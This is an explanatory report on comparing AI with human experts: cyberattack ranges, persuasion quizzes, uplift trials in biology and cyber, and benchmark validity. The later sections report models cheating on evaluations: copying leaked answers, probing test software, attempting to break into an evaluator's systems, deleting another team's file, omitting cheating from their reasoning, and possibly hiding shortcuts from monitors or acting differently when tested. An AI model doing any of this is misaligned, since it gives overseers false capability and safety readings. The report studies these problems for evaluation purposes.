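The agents also raised more false alarms. Of the 71 reports the professionals submitted, only two were invalid, compared with seven of the 22 from the two versions of ARTEMIS. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password when the server had only sent it back to the login page. Each false alarm takes up a firm's staff time but matters less to an attacker, although every failed attempt gives defenders another chance to notice the attack.

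The agents and the professionals missed different flaws. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that required using a graphical interface, but ARTEMIS missed it. ARTEMIS didn't need a browser, however, so it got into an old server that modern browsers would not display. When Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. It had the technical skill to exploit them but had not known where to look.

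GPT-5's performance on the network depended heavily on elicitation. It scored 53.2 with ARTEMIS but 19.4 with CyAgent, a lower score than any professional's. On Cybench's competition challenges, the two combinations scored almost the same, at 48.6% and 45.9%, so an evaluator with only those results would have expected them to do about equally well on the network.

Ten people are too few for a test of statistical significance, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. The test was also easier than a real attack in one important way, because the IT staff knew about it and let through actions they would normally have blocked. Everyone started with a student's account on the network. A professional test usually lasts one to two weeks, and people might have used the extra time better than the agents, most of which stopped early.

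### Attacks without a human baseline

The models in that study date from 2025, and later ones have done much better in simulations. AISI builds cyber ranges, small imitation company networks where an attacker has to complete a long series of steps. At the end of 2025, models could often complete the easiest of the first three stages in one range but rarely the other two. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and a second, previously unsolved range in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in three of ten.

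The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports AISI's estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours for that attack. It describes the ranges as saturated, meaning that they can no longer separate the best models. But nobody has reported how often professionals succeed on them. Mythos Preview would still be less reliable than a typical expert if that expert completed the attack in nine attempts out of ten, but it would be well ahead if only one expert in five could do it.

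The ranges also give the AI initial access to a network that nobody is defending. A real intruder has to get in, avoid detection and then do something harmful, such as stealing data or shutting down equipment. An attacker can skip the first step by buying stolen passwords, so the steps the ranges leave out offer less protection to organisations with weak defences.

### Talking people into wrong answers

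AI that persuades better than people could make fraud and political manipulation more effective, as well as cheaper. Researchers can't ethically test this by trying to defraud people, so they measure changes in opinions or in low-stakes choices. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz with money at stake.

The study had 1,242 participants recruited online, of whom 354 acted as persuaders and 888 took a quiz. Each quiz had ten two-choice questions on general knowledge, visual illusions or future events. Some people took it alone. The others chatted during each question with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and were told only that their partner might be a person or an AI. A random draw decided whether the persuader had to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct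 answers, and human persuaders earned money when their partner chose the answer they argued for.

| Persuader's aim | Chose Claude's answer | Chose the human persuader's answer | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 points (0.8 to 6.1) |
| Wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 points (5.9 to 14.8) |
| Both together | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 points (4.7 to 10.6) |

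Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders when arguing for both right and wrong answers, and its lead was larger for wrong answers. The overall lead is nearly 0.4 standard deviations of individual quiz takers' results. The percentages do not show how many people changed their minds, because some would have chosen the same answer anyway, and a person guessing between two options picks the wrong one half the time. This does not bias the comparison between Claude and the human persuaders, because quiz takers were randomly assigned to one or the other.

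Payment gave the human persuaders a reason to try, which participants in many earlier studies lacked. But they were ordinary online participants, and because they were barred from searching the web or using AI, they had to argue about trivia from memory. Claude was trained on an enormous amount of it. A professional fraudster works from a tested script and chooses a subject he knows. The experiment shows that Claude could be more persuasive than motivated amateurs, which matters for a scheme that would otherwise hire such people, but it doesn't show how Claude compares with a skilled salesman.

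Claude's advantage also shrank over the course of the quiz, while the human persuaders kept their influence. The researchers link this decline to quiz takers discovering that the AI, which misled them on about half of the questions, was unreliable. The decline is reassuring about chatbots that lie constantly, but less so about fraud, where a scammer may tell the victim only the truth until asking for money. Claude's messages also expressed more conviction than the human ones, which may explain part of its success.

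### Opinions, choices and actions

Many persuasion studies ask people for their opinions before and after they read an argument, but someone who agrees that a charity deserves support may never donate. The quiz went further by recording choices that affected participants' pay. These were still small choices, made within minutes of the conversation by people who had agreed to take part. The quiz did not test whether persuasion lasts long enough to change someone's vote or is strong enough to make them transfer their savings.

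A real fraud campaign also has to find targets and get them to reply, whereas the quiz provided an attentive partner for every conversation. People who would ignore an unknown caller are missing from such an experiment, so its success rates would be far too high to predict how often fraud would succeed.

Other comparisons have been less favourable to AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the results of earlier studies and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and people, with an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations. The model, the type of conversation and the subject together explained about 82% of the variation between studies. Because there were few studies, some of that fit could be due to chance, but a live chat with a better model could plausibly give a result like the quiz's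 even though the average is near zero.

This evidence is also old for this field. The quiz used a version of Claude from October 2024, and AISI has since reported that models are becoming more persuasive. Even if AI is no more persuasive than people, it could make persuasion more dangerous by holding far more conversations. If a human caller and an AI both succeed with one person in a thousand, the caller might find a victim every few weeks, while an AI that holds a million conversations would find a thousand victims.

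### How good are the human references?

| | Best human reference | Main weakness | Have models passed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, written questions | Specialists answering in their own fields | No laboratory work | Yes, by a wide margin |
| Biology, computer tasks | 57 highly skilled people on RNA design | Other tasks had 9 to 13 people each | Most people, and occasionally the best |
| Cybersecurity | Ten professionals on a live network | Few people, and no active defence | Nine of the ten, with models from 2025 |
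| Persuasion | 354 paid persuaders | Amateurs, and a quiz instead of real decisions | Yes in the quiz, but not on average across studies |

The written biology tests have the best-matched experts, and models now outscore those experts so clearly that further gains add little to the comparison with people. A future model that scores 75% on VCT would have more knowledge than Mythos 5.1, but both would score far above the average virologist. Comparisons of laboratory work now matter more, and written tests provide no human reference for them.

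The comparison on persuasion has the largest sample but the least expert participants. Evaluators would learn much more about current models from a test against professional fundraisers, with donations as the outcome, than from another quiz with volunteers. The comparison on cybersecurity used professionals, but only ten, and the newest models have not been compared with professionals in this way. Repeating the university study with current models and ten new professionals would cost $20,000 in participants' fees. For $60,000, an evaluator could hire thirty professionals and learn whether the best models now outperform nearly all of them or only the average one.

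## How much does AI change what people can do?

Most of the comparisons so far set AI against people, but someone who wants to cause harm can work with an AI. Suppose that 5% of novices can complete a laboratory procedure with textbooks and a search engine, and 15% can when an AI chatbot advises them. The chatbot's advice has tripled their chance of success. A direct comparison would show only that people are better at the procedure, since the chatbot has no hands and can't do it at all.

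Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have, though AI can also make them worse at it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the label "uplift study" because the term doesn't specify the study's design, what it estimates or the direction of the effect.

### Three groups

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) recommends testing at least three groups on the same tasks: people with ordinary tools such as search engines, people who also have AI, and the AI alone. Researchers should assign people to the first two groups at random, because those who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or more motivated.

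Suppose novices answer 10% of a set of questions correctly with a search engine and 45% with AI, while the AI alone gets 60%. The uplift is the difference between the two groups of novices, which is 35 percentage points. Comparing the AI alone with the novices who had only a search engine shows whether it could do the work in their place. Comparing it with the novices who had AI shows how the person affects the score, which here is 15 points lower with a novice involved. An evaluator who didn't test the AI alone would miss that a user could reach 60% by copying its answers.

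Vaccaro and colleagues also define a synergy ratio, which is the score of people with AI divided by the higher of the scores for people alone and AI alone. The ratio is 45/60 = 0.75 for the questions and 15/5 = 3 for the laboratory procedure. A value above 1 means that people and AI do better together than either does alone.

### Ten points or three times

Uplift can be a difference or a ratio. If H is the success rate of people with ordinary tools and HAI is the rate with AI, then

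difference = HAI − H

ratio = HAI / H.

In the laboratory example, the difference is 15 − 5 = 10 percentage points and the ratio is 15/5 = 3. If 1,000 novices tried the procedure, about 50 would succeed without AI and 150 with it, so AI would add about 100 successes, which is the difference multiplied by the number of attempts. A rise from 50% to 60% would also add about 100 successes, although the ratio is only 1.2. If the success rate rose from 0.1% to 0.3%, the ratio would be 3 again, but AI would add only about two successes.

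The ratio of success rates with and without AI is more useful when nobody knows how many people are trying. If one attack of some kind succeeds every ten years, and AI triples the success rate without changing the number of attempts, we should expect three successes every ten years.

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it is easy to understand and has no units. If people succeed only with AI, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign that AI has given people a new ability. A small study would produce an infinite ratio too easily. If none of 20 people succeeds without AI, their true success rate could still be as high as 14%, so one success in the group with AI would be weak evidence of a new ability.

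They give a fivefold rise as an example of the smallest effect that should concern a safety evaluator. That threshold seems too high for general use. A rise from 5% to 15% would not meet it, and if more than 20% of people can already do a task, a fivefold rise is impossible.

### Why rare successes need many people

With 20 novices in each group of the laboratory example, we would expect one success without AI and three with it. But about one time in five, the AI group would do no better than the other by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 140 people per group. If the success rates were 0.5% and 1.5%, also a threefold rise, it would need about 1,550 people per group.

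Researchers can get more information from each participant by scoring the steps of a task as well as the final result. But someone who gets further with AI may still fail at the end, and a partly finished weapon may do no harm.

### The case for routine trials

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that the usual safety tests don't measure uplift. Benchmarks test the AI without a user. Red teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful material, usually ends once they succeed, without testing whether a user could act on the material or could have found it with a search engine.

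They would therefore make uplift trials a standard part of safety testing. Overlooking a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm, so they want studies to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters. In the laboratory example, that would take about 230 people per group. They also want researchers who claim that a model is safe to show that any uplift is below a limit set in advance, not just report "no significant difference".

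Government safety institutes would review study plans in confidence before data collection, keep secure records of the results and combine evidence from different developers. This would let outsiders check the methods without anyone publishing a guide to misuse. Between trials, the institutes would use a statistical model to predict uplift from benchmark scores, and a high prediction would trigger a new trial.

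There is little data to build such a model on. The proposal's review of public studies lists nine experiments on harmful tasks. Four give no uplift figure, and only one has publicly released data. The reported ratios range from 0.94, which means participants did slightly worse with AI, to 2.5. The experiments differ in their tasks and scoring, so it is hard to tell how much of that range is due to the models.

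### Developers who thought they were faster

The best-known trial of people using AI is METR's experiment on ordinary programming with 16 software developers, reported by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Each developer listed real tasks from a project they worked on regularly, and had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task with equal probability. The 246 tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

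Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The developers never did the same task both ways, so they could not observe the slowdown directly. They also knew their projects extremely well, which left the AI less to contribute. Earlier experiments with simpler, artificial tasks had found that AI made programmers faster. Becker and colleagues warned against applying their result to other settings or later models.

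The slowdown result is out of date because the models are from early 2025. The developers' mistake is still relevant because companies often ask staff how much AI speeds them up. If staff can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, their answers are weak evidence of how fast AI is accelerating AI research.

### Why METR could not simply repeat it

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) published the results in February:

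| Developers | Time taken with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. A cut in pay to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

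Even a few missing tasks of this kind can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each, with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI cuts the total time by 47%, from 38 hours to 20. If the developer withholds the long task, the trial will show no effect.

An outside analysis of the same data gives some support to this. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speedup of 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, which are the tasks they had most reason to withhold from the experiment.

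Timing the work also became harder. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so it was unclear how many hours to count. Some tried different kinds of tasks when they had AI, or wrote more tests and documentation. One developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

METR is considering shorter, better-paid trials and fixed tasks that developers cannot choose. It could also assign each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI, but even more people might then refuse to take part. Trials in other professions are likely to face the same problem as workers come to depend on AI.

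### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest hands-on trial of novices in biology. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The staff assessing the results did not know who had used AI.

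Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, but its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the lower rates they found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

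Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

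The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect of 2025 models on average novices, but it cannot rule out a moderate one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Why written tests suggested more

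One of the models in the trial was o3, which had outscored nearly all the expert virologists on VCT's written questions. Novices also do much better on such questions with AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of computer-based tasks and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with an expert baseline.

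The study also tested AI alone, which often did better than the novices using it. The earlier example of 45% and 60% shows the same pattern, in which people fail to get the AI's best answers or replace its right answers with wrong ones. An evaluator should therefore not treat the novices' score as the highest a user could achieve.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that AI may help much more with computer-based analysis than with physical laboratory work. The two trials fit that view, but they used different tasks and measures of success, and only ten people answered the written questions in the computer-based study.

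A common explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing rather than reading. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching a technique is easier than following a description. But more than half of the novices without AI grew cells, a task the researchers had expected to depend heavily on such skill. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard.

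Bad advice may explain part of the gap. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported on an analysis of participants' conversations with the models. The models had often given incorrect advice, which is hard for novices to spot. Models from 2026 did better.

How long the result stays useful depends on what the main obstacle was. If it was hands-on skill, a better chatbot would change little, but if it was wrong advice, newer models may already have removed it. Finding out would take a new trial with current models, because old conversations don't show what a novice would have done with the right advice.

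### Practice attacks and written plans

Uplift in cybersecurity is easier to test because participants can attack a practice network. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran a trial for AISI with 157 participants, half of whom had AI. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical training. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant. AI helped novices most at the start, which suggests that it helped them get started more than it improved every step.

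Unlike the laboratory trial, this trial measured models with their safeguards on, and half of the participants with AI had a request refused. Someone using a model without safeguards might get more help. The models were from 2025, and AI agents have since completed long practice attacks by themselves. Once an agent can do that, a novice's skill matters much less, and the AI-alone group becomes the most informative of the three.

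When even practising a task would be dangerous, researchers can ask participants for written plans instead. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, 2026) had 527 non-experts plan hypothetical attacks with one of four types of weapon (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear). Some had AI from the start, some had only the internet, and some planned without AI on one day and revised their plans with it on another. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

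The researchers found what they call material uplift for one of the four types. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer exceeded the limit when they tested it again.

They counted an improvement as material uplift only if it was at least a tenth of the scoring scale, was statistically significant after a correction for making many comparisons, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections can hide real risks, so the results for the other three types do not show that AI gave no help. The test of revised plans, on the other hand, could overstate AI's help. Nobody revised a plan without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second day.

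### What trials leave out

For ethical reasons, these trials use safer tasks in place of the dangerous ones, so researchers have to argue that the results also apply to the dangerous tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking how well uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. This can support the argument, but extending the results to the dangerous task itself is still a guess.

Developers have good reason to withhold their tasks and scoring guides, but without them readers cannot judge whether a test was too easy or too hard. Reflection AI reports that it compared novices using its Beam model with novices using Kimi K3, an existing model, on a plan for reconstructing a virus. It describes the study as small and limited to one pathogen, with results that were not statistically significant. Because the baseline was another AI model instead of the search engine that Vaccaro and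 colleagues recommend, the study does not show how much AI has added in total.

Paid volunteers also work under different conditions from attackers. In the laboratory trial, they worked four hours a day and were not allowed to study the subject at home, which an attacker could do. But they had a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded a photo, although one could help an AI identify what had gone wrong. People who use AI every day might get more from the same models. But participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so practice alone may not be enough.

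Models also change faster than researchers can test them. One of the laboratory trial's organisers writes in a post for METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out during the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and the results appeared six months after it ended. The organiser proposes running such trials about every six months and using the results to check the faster written tests that companies run before each release.

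Under this plan, a company might release a model and learn months later that it helps novices more than expected. The company can then tighten its safeguards if the model runs on its own computers. It cannot take back a model that people have downloaded, so the trial of a downloadable model would have to come before its release.

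## Do differences found in tests hold in real work?

An AI that outscores people on a test may still do worse than they do at work, and one that scores below them may be more capable than its score suggests. External validity is the extent to which a test result holds outside the test. Leaked answers, cheating and automatic scoring of well-defined tasks tend to overstate AI performance relative to people, while weak elicitation, small budgets and broken tasks tend to understate it. Evaluators have no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, so they have to check for each one.

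### Answers the AI has already seen

Many programming benchmarks come from the public history of real software projects. Each task is a bug that someone fixed, and the fix is often still online. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it solution contamination when an agent solves a task with information it would not have in the situation the test imitates.

The AI may have read the answer in training, or it may find it during the test. On SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used benchmark of this kind, some models copied the correct fix from the project's own records, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Artificial Analysis therefore replaced the benchmark in its index of coding agents. Replacing this one benchmark raised OpenAI's agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, from 65 points to 76, which put it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. Codex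 had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests.

Evaluators can look for leaks by blocking the likely source and rerunning the test. NIST reports that models' performance fell by about 15% when the company Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosted many of the benchmarks. Some of that kind of drop could come from losing legitimate information, so someone also has to read the transcripts, which record what the agent did. NIST searches transcripts with software and has people confirm each case of cheating it reports, but it warns that the software may miss others.

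Transcripts are less useful if the model saw the answer in training, because it can write the answer down without looking anything up. Test designers usually guard against this by writing new questions and keeping them private, like the unpublished physics calculations in TheoPhysEval.

### Cheating

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut that the rules forbid or that is outside the scope of the task. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some of AISI's hacking tests. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target, or probed the test software for the answer. In one test, which a setup mistake had made impossible, the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

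More capable models did not cheat more often in these tests. AISI thinks the details of a model's training strongly affect how much it cheats, so an evaluator can't estimate this from the model's capability.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check either. Models did not consistently report their cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left out the forbidden action, and in some cases it discussed whether an action would be cheating before the model took it. AISI uses a second AI to review everything the model did, and AISI staff also read transcripts before publishing results. To estimate how many cases the second AI misses, AISI tested it on examples of cheating that people had already found.

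*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting when an agent cheats on programming problems: extra tests hidden from the agent, an AI judge, and a check for changes to the test files. The AI judge was very effective in clear-cut cases, and the hidden tests added little.

AI models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these rates range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

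Suppose models A and B can each solve 40% of a benchmark's tasks honestly. When they can't solve a task, A cheats 0.8% of the time and B 62.8%, and the scoring program never detects it. A then scores 40.5% and B scores 77.7%. If people score 60%, B appears well ahead of them, although it is no more capable than A. Few benchmarks would be distorted this much, because not every task offers a shortcut that works.

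Counting every cheating run as a failure can understate a model's ability, since a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. An evaluator can calculate the score twice, counting cheating runs first as failures and then as successes. If the two scores are far apart, the only remedy is to close the loopholes and run the test again. AISI says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

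These cheating rates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. It cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, a test by the Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. That was still the lowest rate on the test. The next-lowest was 39%, and Grok's was 78%. A rate from one set of scenarios should therefore not be used to correct scores on another benchmark.

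### Work that passes the tests but isn't good enough

Programming benchmarks usually score code by running automated tests on it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three software projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes for SWE-bench Verified and said whether they would accept them. Their acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automated score. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

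Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review changes that people had written. If they accept 70% of the human changes and 35% of the AI's, for example, the AI's rate is half the human rate, which is a fairer comparison than 35% against a perfect score. After METR made this kind of correction, agents achieved about half of what the benchmark suggested. METR also found weaker evidence that AI's work was improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the automatic one.

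Some of the rejected changes were badly written or broke other parts of the program, and some did not do what the task required, even though they had passed the tests. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports an earlier study of 18 real tasks, in which researchers judged whether a project could accept an agent's work without substantial extra effort. They looked for missing tests, missing documentation and poor formatting as well as code that didn't work. Marking a sample by hand like this is the simplest way to check an automatic score.

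But a maintainer's verdict can make an AI look less capable than it is. Human contributors normally get comments on a rejected change and try again, and an agent that could do the same might have many more changes accepted. The right standard also depends on the risk. The maintainers' standard is the relevant one for a company that wants agents to replace its programmers. For misuse, the automatic score may be more accurate, because malicious software doesn't need tidy documentation to work.

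Research papers are even harder to mark automatically. AI as Normal Technology describes a study in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them because of results from poor or artificial data. This method could favour people, because the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also too few to estimate a success rate.

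Tests that judge complete pieces of work can also show fast progress. The Center for AI Safety tests agents on whole freelance jobs, such as those on the website Upwork. IT Brew reports that the best agents now do passable work on about a fifth of these jobs, up from 2.5% a year earlier. An evaluator who noted only that agents still fail at most of the jobs would miss this roughly eightfold improvement.

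### Tests that are unfair to the AI

Faulty tasks can make an AI fail even when it follows the instructions. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the instructions specified a single space in the output, but the output had to have two to pass a hidden test. OpenAI reviewed the benchmark's 731 public tasks and withdrew its endorsement. Software first flagged 286 suspicious tasks, AI agents examined each one, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found faults in 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%). Five experienced developers reviewed the same cases separately and found faults in 249 (34.1%).

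Some tests rejected solutions that worked, while others checked requirements that the task description had left out or described misleadingly. These faults lower the AI's score. They also make people look too good in comparison if readers assume that a human programmer would get everything right, because a person given the same instructions would often fail too. But some tests checked so little that they passed incomplete work, which inflates the AI's score.

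The top score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% of the tasks are faulty, only 72.6% are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least 56 faulty ones. It could have passed some because of shallow tests and others by copying answers, so a score higher than the share of sound tasks is a reason to look for leaked answers.

Weak elicitation is harder to detect, because an agent that lacks the right tool can look like one that lacks the ability. On the university network that Lin and colleagues used, GPT-5 scored nearly three times as many points with one agent program as with another. Evaluators can check for weak elicitation by trying several sets of tools and prompts, or by giving the agent a hint when it gets stuck. If a small hint is enough, the agent was closer to succeeding than its score suggested. Outside teams can also try to beat the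 evaluator's result.

To check whether the budget was large enough, an evaluator can plot the score against the time or money spent. If the score is still rising at the limit, the test ended too soon. However, an agent may not use all of a generous budget. In the study of the two research papers, both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for AI fees unspent. They could see how much they had used, and the researchers had encouraged them to spend the budget. Better instructions might have prevented the agents from stopping early, or stopping early might reflect poor planning that would also hold them back in real work.

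### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the two. It might follow the rules more carefully when it detects a test, so a low cheating rate could be falsely reassuring. It might also hold back a dangerous ability, which would make people look further ahead of it than they are. Recognising a test does not by itself change the score, so evaluators also have to show that the model's behaviour changes.

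Evaluators can check whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by removing details that reveal the test, such as an artificial company name, and seeing whether the results change. They can also compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in similar real work. OpenAI bases some safety tests on conversations that represent difficult cases from actual use. It introduced them because older tests had become too easy, but realistic material should also be harder to recognise as a test. A model's written reasoning is useful evidence if it mentions being in a test, but the lack of such a remark proves little, since AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning.

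Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that developers may inadvertently train models to hide their shortcuts from monitors. If evaluators see less cheating in a new model, it may therefore be cheating less or hiding it better.

### OpenAI's figures on its own research

Companies that use agents every day can observe how well the agents do real work. OpenAI reports that, on real research tasks of two to four hours, the success rate of agents working alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35% over the same period.

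Success varied greatly with the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's November post with details from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are single tasks, so they may overlap.

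| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

OpenAI had explained its method in September, when it published figures for January to July. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the human time was an estimate of how long a person would take. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in those data needed a person to intervene at least once. The November figures count only work done without help. The writer Ramez Naam notes in *The Real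 World vs the Graphs* that OpenAI also updated its method in November, so the other details may have changed too.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes could greatly distort the success rate. Suppose the classifier can't judge 30 of 100 tasks, and 32 of the other 70 succeed. The reported rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32%, if all the uncertain tasks failed, to 62%, if they all succeeded. The direction of the error is unclear because researchers may say nothing when they abandon a failed attempt or when they use a good result.

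The rise in the success rate since March could also overstate or understate how much the models improved, because researchers choose which tasks to give to agents. They may have learned to avoid work that agents do badly, which would raise the success rate without any improvement in the models. As the models improved, researchers may also have begun giving them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed.

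These rates also lack a human baseline. Some requests are vague or turn out to be impossible, so researchers would not complete every task either. A success rate of 46% shows how often OpenAI can leave an agent to work alone, but the shortfall from 100% does not measure the gap between AI and people.

### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

In November 2026, Naam used the companies' data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published similar data for one period. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating from METR's time horizons gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as his figures.

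OpenAI's success rates for the two lengths of task allow a rough check. The calculation takes 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups, and draws METR's curve through the two rates:

| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The October 80% horizon agrees with Naam's, but partly by luck, because the calculation includes none of his adjustments and extends the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours. The 50% horizons are more reliable because they are closer to the data.

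Naam also argues that the 80% horizon at OpenAI is growing much more slowly than forecasts predicted, and the table fits this. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is not dramatically slower than the 3.6 months reported for METR's newest tasks. Much of the apparent stagnation therefore comes from using the 80% threshold.

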